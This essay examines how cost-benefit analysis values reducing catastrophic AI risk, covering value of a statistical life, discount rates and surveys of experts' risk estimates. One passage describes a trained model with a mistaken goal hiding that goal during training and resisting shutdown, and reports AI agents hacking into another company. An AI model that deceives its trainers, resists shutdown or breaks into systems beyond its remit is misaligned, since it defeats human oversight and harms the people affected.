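# Discounting and consumer sovereignty in cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk

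## How cost-benefit analysis puts a price on avoiding catastrophe

Under cost-benefit analysis (CBA), a policy passes if its benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs. Governments routinely apply it to rules that save lives, such as road-safety and pollution standards. Since the early 2000s, a small number of economists, lawyers and philosophers have used it to study how much a society should spend to reduce the risk of disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. More recently, they have applied it to disasters that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause.

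Cost-benefit analyses of catastrophe depend on two premises that economists usually take for granted. The first, consumer sovereignty, is that a benefit is worth what the people who receive it would give up for it. An analyst who accepts this premise tries to find out what people would pay to survive, rather than judge how good humanity's survival is in some larger sense. The second, discounting, is that costs and benefits count for less the later they come. These premises cause little trouble when the policy is a crash barrier, but they matter a great deal for an event that could end humanity's future, because most of the people with something to lose do not exist yet. They cannot pay for anything, and any benefits to them are decades or centuries away.

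### The terms

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get a benefit or avoid a harm. For risks of death, economists use it to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total many people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer person would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Economists infer these amounts mostly from wages in dangerous jobs or from questionnaires. The VSL measures how people trade money against small risks, not what a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

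Real figures are close to that invented one. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation's main VSL for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At these values, avoiding even a modest risk of death is worth a lot of money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head.

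The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down later costs and benefits. At 3% a year, a dollar ten years from now counts as 74 cents today, and a dollar fifty years from now as 23 cents. US agencies have used rates from 2% to 7%, on the grounds that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer good things sooner.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If humanity ever recovers, even after many thousands of years, the event was not an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley therefore also use a wider category, the global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. A global catastrophe from which humanity recovers may look much the same as an existential one to the people alive when it happens, but it destroys less of humanity's future.

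### The test and a worked example

For a programme that makes a catastrophe less likely, the test in its simplest form is:

benefit = cut in the probability of catastrophe × lives at stake × value per life × discount factor

In symbols, B = Δp × N × v × D, and the programme passes if B is larger than its cost, C. Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so a programme that lowers the risk from 3.0% to 2.9% has a Δp of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. v reflects consumer sovereignty because it comes from what people would pay. The discount factor D equals 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the catastrophe would strike.

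Suppose a hypothetical country of 100 million people is considering a safety programme that costs $9 billion today and lowers by 1 in 100,000 the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone ten years from now. If we assume for simplicity that nobody dies of anything else in the meantime, the programme saves 1,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that benefit is worth $10 billion, a little more than the cost. But discounted at 3% a year for ten years, it is worth only $7.44 billion today, so the programme fails the cost-benefit test.

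Now suppose that, if the country survives, 200 million further people will live there, on average fifty years from now, and that none of them will ever exist if it does not. The analyst can add a term for them:

B = Δp × v × (N × D + w × F × D′)

F is the number of future people, D′ is the discount factor for their more distant lives, and w is the weight on future people. A weight of 0 leaves them out and gives a present-generation estimate, while a weight of 1 treats a future life like a present one, apart from the discount. With w = 1, the programme saves another 2,000 lives in expectation, worth $20 billion before discounting and $4.56 billion after it. This brings the total to $12 billion, so the programme passes, though a weight of a little over one third would be enough.

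The result moves just as easily with the discount rate:

| Discount rate | People now alive | Future people, full weight | Total | Against a cost of $9bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.05bn | $12.16bn | $21.21bn | Passes, barely, even without future people |
| 3% | $7.44bn | $4.56bn | $12.00bn | Passes only with future people |
| 7% | $5.08bn | $0.68bn | $5.76bn | Fails either way |

At a 7% discount rate, giving full and equal weight to 200 million future people is worth less than a billion dollars. An analyst can therefore treat future people as moral equals in w and still cancel nearly all of the effect through D′.

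Consumer sovereignty gives no value for the weight w, because we cannot survey future people or observe which jobs they take. The $10 million in the example is a figure for people now alive. The weight has to come either from a moral argument or from what living people would pay for the sake of their descendants. Jones includes the same kind of term in his model, adding it to the value of living people's remaining lives, but sets it to zero in his baseline. He notes that adding the term is mathematically simple but that choosing its value raises complicated philosophical issues.

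### Where the approach came from

The precedent that later authors cite is *Catastrophe* (2004), a book by Richard Posner, an American judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law. Jason Matheny followed in 2007 with a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Both used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid various existential risks. Shulman and Thornley cite Matheny's paper as an example of a practice they reject, which is to count future people when calculating how much good a measure does per dollar and then compare the result with thresholds from standard cost-benefit analysis. They argue that a government that funded everything on that basis would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Economists took up AI in particular from about 2023, when Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles analysed how a government should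 best regulate it. In 2024 Jones asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for economic growth of 10% a year. His 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and examines spending on safety. Like Shulman and Thornley, he finds that large sums can pass a cost-benefit test even when future people are given no weight.

### Which AI disasters, and how likely they are

These calculations concern two kinds of harm. One is deadly misuse, where people use an AI system to kill on a large scale. Jones imagines a data centre full of expert-level AI biochemists that could design a virus ten times as deadly and as virulent as smallpox. The other is loss of control, where an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it.

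Small versions of the fault that could lead to loss of control already exist. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, but a score rarely captures exactly what they want. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model kept running to the right. This is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a mistaken goal would have reason to perform well in training, hide the goal and resist shutdown later. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects this worry to an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Researchers disagree about whether to fear loss of control or malicious use more. *L'IA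 menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, from the French outlet Alliancy, reports that 37.9% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 named malicious use, including cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years.

An analyst can look up how often traffic deaths happen. No global catastrophe has ever occurred, so the probabilities have to come from judgement. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use because the AI systems in question, unlike nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, do not exist yet.

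The best-known estimates of catastrophic AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3% (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, 2026). Roughly half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Only about one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts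 drew its list.

Forecasters give lower probabilities when the date is nearer and the event is more clearly defined. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. These estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, but exclude futures in which humans lose power but stay alive. Estimates are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, defined as at least a million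 deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of AI "doom" ranging from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by the word. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Among them, it reports, three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a further group held that too little is known to estimate it.

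Answers also vary with the wording of the question. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions, one of which adds a hundred-year limit, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 the medians across three versions were 5% or 10%. The difference is fairly small in absolute terms, but it doubles the result of a formula that multiplies by the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the group framed the question. Answers to other questions in the survey series also call for caution. In the 2024 round, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but the date moved to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. At a Harvard event, an audience that answered an adapted version of the extinction question gave a median in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential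 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Wording can explain only part of the gap between that median and the survey's, since the audience had chosen to attend and picked their answers from ranges.

None of these figures can go straight into the formula. A CBA of a ten-year programme requires the risk over those ten years, and a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 1% per decade. More importantly, the surveys estimate the size of the risk, while the formula requires Δp, the amount by which a programme would reduce it. The study of 272 experts comes closest to estimating Δp. When respondents assumed that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, only five risks stayed above the 10% line instead of 18. But this count doesn't show how much the risks fell, since a risk would drop off the list whether it fell from 11% to 9% or from 50% to 1%.

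Analysts therefore fall back on their own judgement for Δp. Shulman and Thornley assume that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They defend this by imagining a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They think this is a low threshold, and their argument holds as long as the true figure is at least that high. Another mismatch concerns N and v. AI Impacts' question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but a VSL measures only what people would pay to avoid dying, not what they would pay to avoid living on without control over their future.

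## Valuing survival by what people would pay

The economist W. H. Hutt brought the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" into use in the 1930s, most fully in *Economists and the Public* (1936). In markets, people decide what an economy produces by buying some things and refusing others, and Hutt thought they stay sovereign as long as they haven't handed that power to political authorities. Cost-benefit analysis extends the idea from markets to goods that aren't sold, such as clean air or a lower chance of dying in a pandemic, so the analyst has to estimate what people would have paid for them.

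Economists defend the premise on two grounds. People usually know more about their own lives than an official does, including how much they would mind giving up a better car for a little more safety. And even when an official does know better, many people object to his spending their money according to his own taste. Both arguments count equally against overruling citizens whether the official thinks they are too careless about AI or too timid.

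### How agencies measure it

Apart from surveys, the evidence comes mostly from jobs. Economists compare the pay of workers with similar skills and experience but different risks of being killed at work, and treat the extra pay in the more dangerous jobs as the price of the extra risk. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists consumer purchases alongside job choices as ways people already pay for safety. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, give safer cars and bike helmets as examples. A 2025 OECD review covered 277 VSL studies from 49 countries.

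The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a table updated in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the value for inflation and growth in real incomes.

Britain's Department for Transport has in recent years used a VSL of somewhat more than £2 million, about a fifth of the American value, based largely on a survey from the late 1990s. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth a little over £20,000, or roughly half a year's British output per head. So Jones's result that avoiding such a risk is worth more than a year's income depends on using an American VSL. Under the British Treasury's appraisal rules, *The Green Book* (2026), officials should express benefits in money where possible, but it lists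 national security as something they generally can't express that way. An official who classed AI misuse as a security threat might therefore describe the danger in words and leave it out of the calculation.

US agencies don't fully follow consumer sovereignty, because they generally apply one average value to everyone even though WTP for safety varies with income and age. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a lower value for people over 65, and after a public outcry agencies stopped discounting older people's lives. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for children at twice the adult figure, or $26 million, for use in sensitivity tests. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, with respondents such as parents in Milan and Orlando,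 and that the value of a person's safety would halve on their eighteenth birthday. The choice would matter for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. A little over a fifth of Americans are under 18, so doubling the value for children would raise the total benefit of preventing the catastrophe by about the same fraction.

### The EPA's retreat from the method

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Until then it had valued each life at roughly $11.7 million, The Daily Beast reports. Preventing deaths from these two pollutants had provided most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades, according to Hubbell and Krupnick. The EPA's reason for the change, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), was that comparing costs with monetised benefits had conveyed more certainty than the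 evidence justified. The agency said it would keep counting emissions while it looked for better techniques.

The change came with a rule on gas turbines. In its economic analysis, the EPA (2026) estimates that the rule will save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million, at a 3% discount rate. It reports the effect on nitrogen oxides in tons, with a net increase of 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and a net decrease of 15 to 296 tons in 2032. Because the savings are in dollars and the emissions are in tons, a reader can't tell whether the rule does more good than harm.

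The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that the agency would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). In May he told a congressional committee that the agency was developing a more precise way to price health benefits (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says*, 2026). Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a commentary hostile to the policy, says it has spread to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and that the EPA now also gives no value to cuts in nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the federal system for pricing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" in an email quoted by Carrier Management (2026).

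Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the EPA had published uncertainty ranges for its benefit estimates for decades, and that costs are uncertain too. The turbine analysis has six lines on the uncertainty in its costs and still reports those costs in dollars. Economists outside the agency still use the old method. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates about $780 billion in harm from the extra air pollution caused by the repeals of standards for cars and for power plants.

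For AI, this dispute matters more than whether a life is valued at $10 million or $14.2 million. Decades of epidemiology link fine particles to early deaths, but estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and of how much any programme would change it, rest on judgement. An agency that assigns a benefit no value until it trusts the modelling would therefore assign none to AI safety.

### When the risk is not small

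Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, which is more than US output per head (about $85,000) or consumption per head ($56,000). The figure is 1% of a $10 million value per life. That value was estimated from people facing risks near 1 in 10,000, but Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger.

The economist Danial Lashkari sets out why this is a problem in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. The VSL is a rate of exchange at the margin. If u(c) is the wellbeing a living person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero, then:

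VSL = u(c) / u′(c)

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying. The denominator, u′(c), is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings. It is small while the person still has most of their income, which makes the VSL large. But u′(c) rises with each dollar they give up, so they will pay less for the hundredth of many equal reductions in risk than for the first.

As a simplified example, suppose a person consumes c = $56,000 a year, has a VSL of $10 million, and can pay only out of this year's consumption to remove a risk p of dying at the end of the year. The straight-line estimate of what they would pay, as a share of consumption, is X = p × VSL / c. Suppose also that halving their consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable to them. Jones assumes this curvature, which economists write as θ = 2. The most the person would pay is then a share X / (1 + X) of their consumption.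 The least they would accept as compensation for bearing the risk is a share X / (1 − X), and once X reaches 1, no sum is enough.

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $980 | $1,020 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 | $12,200 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 | No sum is enough |
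| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $53,000 | No sum is enough |

For everyday risks the two amounts barely differ, so economists can use the extra wages people accept for risky work to estimate what they would pay to avoid risk. But in this example no payment would persuade people to accept a risk above 0.56%, so at 1% the analyst has to decide which amount to use. The choice depends partly on what rights people have. If they are entitled not to have AI developers gamble with their lives, the developers ought to buy their consent, which at 1% they couldn't do at any price. Cost-benefit analyses of safety spending nearly always use the smaller amount, what people would pay.

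Spreading the payments over time weakens both results. A person who pays $100,000 over twenty years gives up $5,000 a year, less than a tenth of their consumption. A person can also borrow, but the whole world can't, because there is nobody outside it to lend.

The curvature also matters less for a realistic programme than for eliminating the whole risk. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points, the size Shulman and Thornley assume, straight multiplication overstates the person's WTP by only about 18%. It is much less reliable for valuing the removal of the entire risk, or for deciding what share of GDP to spend. In Jones's model, a linear shortcut puts recommended spending at 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% under the full solution.

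How quickly WTP departs from the straight line depends on θ, and the evidence doesn't favour Jones's value. Lashkari shows that when income rises by 1%, the VSL rises by θ per cent plus a smaller term. He cites studies that put the total rise between 0.5% and 1%, which implies a θ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. With θ at 0.5, the person in the example would pay about $55,000 of their $56,000 to remove a 1% risk. Nobody can live for a year on the remaining $1,000 or so, so curvature must increase sharply at some point, but studies of small risks don't show where.

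### Covid-19 and other catastrophes that kill

Robert Hall, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow applied this reasoning to a real disaster in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (2020). They estimated that, to avoid every death from the virus, a society would give up 28% of one year's consumption if the virus killed 0.44% of the population, and 41% if it killed 0.81%. Willingness to pay therefore rises by less than half when the death rate nearly doubles.

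Jones's introduction to his AI paper gives the first figure as 28% of GDP, but it is 28% of consumption, or about 18% of GDP by his own figures for the US. The share is also lower than the 44% that the simplified example would give for a 0.44% risk, because Covid mostly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose. An AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages, so avoiding the same death rate should be worth more.

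The US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the pandemic, against a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones uses this as a benchmark but warns that few people think 4% was the optimal amount. It also doesn't refute the larger estimate of 28%, because that is what people would pay to prevent all the deaths, which no lockdown could do.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that a government can't evaluate large disasters one at a time. Paying to avoid the first leaves people poorer, so they would give up less to avoid the second, and a set of programmes can fail a cost-benefit test together even if each would pass alone. The same thing happens in the simplified example, where removing one 1% risk of death is worth 64% of a year's consumption, but removing two is worth 78% rather than 128%. An analyst who finds separately that people would pay large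 sums to avoid nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe therefore can't add those sums together.

Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, adds deaths to a model that had mainly dealt with lost consumption. They use the VSL to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, and find that people would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. For most people, a 5% chance of dying is much worse than losing 5% of their income for sure, so models of disaster that leave out deaths can greatly understate the value of prevention.

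### Objections to relying on what people would pay

Workers can learn from colleagues and accident records how dangerous their job is, but nobody has learned from experience how dangerous advanced AI is, and survey answers about unfamiliar risks tend to be unstable. Analysts avoid much of this problem by taking the value of safety from risks people understand and the probability of harm from experts. The EPA did the same with fine particles, because few citizens know how much a cut in particle levels lowers their chance of dying. But this method weakens the claim to defer to people's own judgement. A citizen who thinks AI is harmless would pay nothing for protection from it, yet the analyst keeps only their preference for safety and replaces their belief about the risk with the experts' estimate. Experts can also be wrong, and Lashkari lists overconfidence among the biases that might distort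 their estimates of AI risk.

WTP also depends on ability to pay. A poor person may offer little for safety because they have little, not because they value their life less. Using a single national VSL hides this problem within a country, but it returns when the victims are spread over the whole world. If each country's own VSL is used, a death in a poor country counts for a small fraction of an American death. Using the American value everywhere would justify programmes that people in poor countries couldn't afford. Defenders of CBA reply that it should measure only whether a policy is worth its cost to the people who pay, and that taxes and benefits are a better way to deal with inequality. That is reasonable for a national road-safety rule, but less convincing when a few rich countries make decisions about a risk that everyone bears, because there is no world government to redistribute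 afterwards.

If AI makes people much richer, they will pay more to stay alive, so the technology that threatens survival would also raise its value. The size of the increase again depends on θ. With Jones's value of 2, the VSL grows about twice as fast as income, while the studies that Lashkari cites suggest it grows more slowly than income.

Another objection is that adding up individual WTP ignores whether everyone could die at once. In a country of 100 million, one hazard might be certain to kill 1 million people, while another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If nobody knows beforehand who the million will be, each person faces a 1% risk in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is the same. Adding up individual WTP therefore gives the same value for preventing either hazard, although many people would think the second much worse. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is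 the same as the death of all individuals. When everyone dies, no one is left to grieve, which removes one harm of ordinary deaths. But everything people hoped would outlast them also disappears, and workers don't consider that loss when choosing between jobs with different risks.

Analysts could add a premium for large disasters, but Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a preference for avoiding catastrophes conflicts with a preference for sharing risk equally. Concentrating the danger on 1 million known people would rule out the death of all 100 million, but it would be unfair to the million. Supporters of the plain sum can say that it at least treats each person's risk alike. They have a harder time explaining why the end of a society should add nothing to the total.

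The last objection is that people's choices don't always serve their interests. Someone may take a dangerous job because it is the only one in town, or because the employer hid the risk. The wage premium then reflects poor options or poor information. Survey answers have a different weakness, since respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. Using both kinds of evidence helps, because their errors have different causes. Still, the British and American values differ so widely that there is considerable doubt about how high the value should be. The best reply to the objection is that an analyst who sets aside people's choices must defend some other account of what is good for them.

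### Measuring wellbeing instead of money

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, has developed the main alternative, notably in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). Instead of adding up what people would pay, an analyst estimates each person's wellbeing under each policy and combines the results in a social welfare function:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

Here u₁ is the first person's wellbeing, and g determines how much a gain counts at different levels of wellbeing. Utilitarians add the numbers up unchanged. Adler favours prioritarianism, which uses a g that makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. Analysts can get a similar result more simply with distributional weights, multiplying each money amount from ordinary CBA by a weight that falls as the recipient's income rises.

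Suppose a programme removes a risk that only one person faces. That person has an income of $200,000 and would pay $36,000 to avoid the risk, but the programme costs $6,000 to someone with an income of $20,000. It passes ordinary CBA with a net benefit of $30,000. If we instead weight each person's gain or loss by one over their income, the benefit is 0.18 and the cost is 0.30, so the programme fails. In practice the rich person might compensate the poor one, and the programme would then pass under both methods, but it passes ordinary CBA even without compensation.

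Such weights would have a mixed effect on the case for AI safety. An extinction-level catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, and a method based on wellbeing would not give rich people's survival a higher value just because they can pay more for it. Deaths in poor countries would count for much more than they do under local VSLs. A prioritarian might also give extra weight to saving the young, who have had less of life so far. On the cost side, the result would depend heavily on who pays. A programme could pass a cost-benefit test if it were funded by a tax on AI companies' shareholders but fail if it were funded by a tax on food.

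This approach requires someone to choose g and compare one person's wellbeing with another's, which brings back the official's own preferences that consumer sovereignty was meant to keep out. Adler replies that counting every dollar equally is an ethical choice too. In 2023 the White House budget office allowed agencies to use distributional weights, but in 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance, which doesn't provide for them.

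### People who cannot bid

A social welfare function can include people who aren't born yet, because the analyst chooses whose wellbeing to count. Ordinary CBA relies on what people would pay, which future people can't reveal, and official rules on scope don't solve this problem. *The Green Book* restricts British appraisals to UK residents and excludes "potential residents". The phrase may be aimed at would-be immigrants, and a sixty-year appraisal will in practice count benefits to people born during it. But the standard period for a regulation is only ten years, and people who would exist only if a catastrophe were avoided are potential residents in the fullest sense.

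Valuing children's safety raises a smaller version of this problem. Toddlers can't state what they would pay for safety either, so researchers ask parents what they would pay, or an agency assigns the child the adult value. Similarly, the value given to future people's survival depends either on how much living people care about them or on a weight the analyst chooses.

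## What the discount rate contains

In the hypothetical country with the $9 billion safety programme, giving future people full weight added $12.16 billion to the benefits at a discount rate of 1%, but only $0.68 billion at 7%. Economists have defended rates almost that far apart, partly because the discount rate combines several reasons for caring less about later benefits, such as impatience, risk and the expectation that people will be richer, and some of these make little sense when the benefit is staying alive.

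### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. Suppose a government wants to make total wellbeing over time as large as possible, but marks wellbeing down by a small percentage, δ, for every year it has to wait. This δ is pure time preference. Let c₀ be what the average person consumes today and c_t what the average person will consume in t years. As before, u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings to someone who consumes c. A dollar today adds u′(c₀), while a dollar in year t adds u′(c_t)/(1 + δ)^t. The discount factor is the second amount divided by the first:

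D = u′(c_t) / [u′(c₀) × (1 + δ)^t]

To get a yearly rate from this, we need two assumptions. One is that consumption grows at a steady rate g, so that c_t = c₀ × (1 + g)^t. The other is that u′(c) is proportional to 1/c^θ, where θ is the same curvature that limits what people would pay to avoid large risks of death. If θ is 1, an extra dollar does half as much for someone who consumes twice as much. If θ is 2, it does a quarter as much. The discount factor becomes:

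D = 1 / [(1 + δ) × (1 + g)^θ]^t

Since D also equals 1/(1 + r)^t, it follows that 1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^θ. For small rates this is very nearly:

r = δ + θg

This is the Ramsey rule. Many economists write η or n instead of θ. The product θg is the growth term, which discounts later money because the people who receive it will probably be richer.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that accompanies *The Green Book*, sets δ at 0.5%, θ at 1 and g at 2%, which gives 2.5%. It then adds 1% for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals normally leave out, for a total of 3.5%. The growth term therefore makes up more than half of the rate. With pure time preference of 0.5% alone, a person's wellbeing a century from now would count for 61% as much as a person's wellbeing today.

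### What the money could earn elsewhere

Another argument for discounting is based on opportunity cost rather than wellbeing. A million dollars invested at 7% a year grows to $29 million in fifty years. If a public programme costs a million dollars now and produces benefits worth $20 million in fifty years, our descendants would be better off if we invested the money and gave them the proceeds. On this view, the government should discount at the rate of return on private investment, because its spending forgoes that return.

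*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Robinson 1990) explains when this argument leads to the same rate as people's own preferences. In a competitive economy without taxes or uncertainty, people save until the interest rate just compensates them for waiting, and firms invest until their least profitable project earns that rate. The interest rate then measures both the compensation people require for waiting and the return on additional investment. Taxes make the two differ, because a firm might earn 7% on a project while the saver who financed it keeps only 3%.

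From the 1960s, economists such as Kenneth Arrow undermined the case for using the higher rate. A public programme displaces some private investment, but taxpayers also pay for it by consuming less, and some of its benefits are later reinvested. Analysts can account for this by adjusting the programme's cost once, then discounting at the rate at which consumers trade present for future consumption. If each dollar of spending displaces 20 cents of investment, and each dollar of investment is worth $2 of consumption, the programme costs society $1.20 per dollar spent. Raising the cost by 20% counts against the programme much less than discounting its benefits by an extra four percentage points every year for a century.

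The opportunity-cost argument has a further weakness when the programme is meant to prevent extinction, because an investment fund can compensate our descendants for a worse climate but not for never having existed. The argument could still show that a government should invest now and buy more safety later, but only if the catastrophe comes after that safety is bought and somebody sets the money aside.

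### Reading the rate or choosing it

In a mid-1990s chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Arrow and several co-authors named two approaches to the discount rate. Under the descriptive approach, an analyst infers the rate from markets and people's choices. Under the prescriptive approach, the analyst decides on ethical grounds how much later wellbeing should count and how much a dollar is worth to a richer person.

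The parameters of the Ramsey rule can be chosen on ethical grounds or to match market returns. In the debate over climate change, Nicholas Stern chose a rate of pure time preference (δ) of 0.1% because he thought that only the chance of extinction justified discounting future wellbeing. With an elasticity of marginal utility (θ) of 1 and growth of 1.3%, he got a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus chose a δ of 1.5% and a θ of 2 so that the formula, with growth of 2%, would match a market return of about 5.5%. A dollar of climate damage a century from now is worth 25 cents today at Stern's rate and about half a cent at Nordhaus's.

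The descriptive approach applies consumer sovereignty to choices over time. If people would rather have $100 now than $105 next year, a government that taxes them to produce the $105 is overruling them, just as it would be if it made them buy more safety than they wanted. But people's choices don't imply a single discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while economists typically use about 5% in models of the whole economy. A dollar received in ten years is worth 6 cents today at 33% and 61 cents at 5%. The experimental results also vary widely with context, and people tend to be less patient about health than about money.

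Preferences can also change as the date approaches. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. An analyst who wants to defer to such a person has to decide which of these choices to respect.

Even if everyone discounted at the same rate, that wouldn't show that governments should use it. Robinson points out that David Hume and Jeremy Bentham, who influenced economists' utilitarian tradition, treated people's bias towards the present as a weakness that government should correct. In the later debate, he writes, philosophers accepted discounting because of the opportunity-cost argument, which economists were abandoning, while economists relied on deference to people's preferences, which philosophers found unconvincing. A person's impatience about their own money is also weak evidence about how to trade their benefits against somebody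 else's. Whether pure time preference between generations is ever fair is a moral question.

Anyone can check market rates, but they change over time. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) based the 3% rate in its 2003 guidance on the real return on long-term government debt. By 2023 the thirty-year average of that return had fallen to 1.7%. A dollar in fifty years is worth 23 cents today at 3% and 43 cents at 1.7%, so the fall in bond yields nearly doubled the present value of protecting people fifty years from now. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, objected in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* that choosing the rate is an ethical decision and that OMB's method was arbitrary. The objection is partly right, because using bond yields to value the lives of people who can't buy bonds is an ethical choice, but the yields are still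 evidence of how living people trade money over time.

### How much the rate matters after a century

Suppose a programme prevents human extinction this year, and humanity's survival is worth the same amount every year from then on. At a discount rate r, a dollar a year forever is worth 1/r dollars today. The payments after year 100 are the same stream delayed by a century, so their share of the total is 1/(1 + r)^100.

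| Discount rate | Value today of $1 a year forever | Share of it that falls after year 100 | Years until half the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 37% | 70 |
| 2% | $50 | 14% | 35 |
| 3% | $33 | 5% | 23 |
| 7% | $14 | 0.1% | 10 |

At a 3% discount rate, everything after the next hundred years accounts for only a twentieth of the present value of humanity's future, even if humanity lasts for millions of years. At 7%, half the value comes from about the first ten years. However, the table assumes that each year of survival is worth the same amount of money, and the growth term makes that assumption questionable.

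### Does growth make survival worth less?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the growth term doesn't belong in decisions about extinction. The term reflects that an extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich, but rich people have at least as much to lose by dying as poor people. Ord therefore sets the growth term to zero when the benefit is survival, which leaves only δ.

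The UK Treasury's guidance discounts effects on health and life at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, because the wellbeing from an extra year of life doesn't fall as incomes rise.

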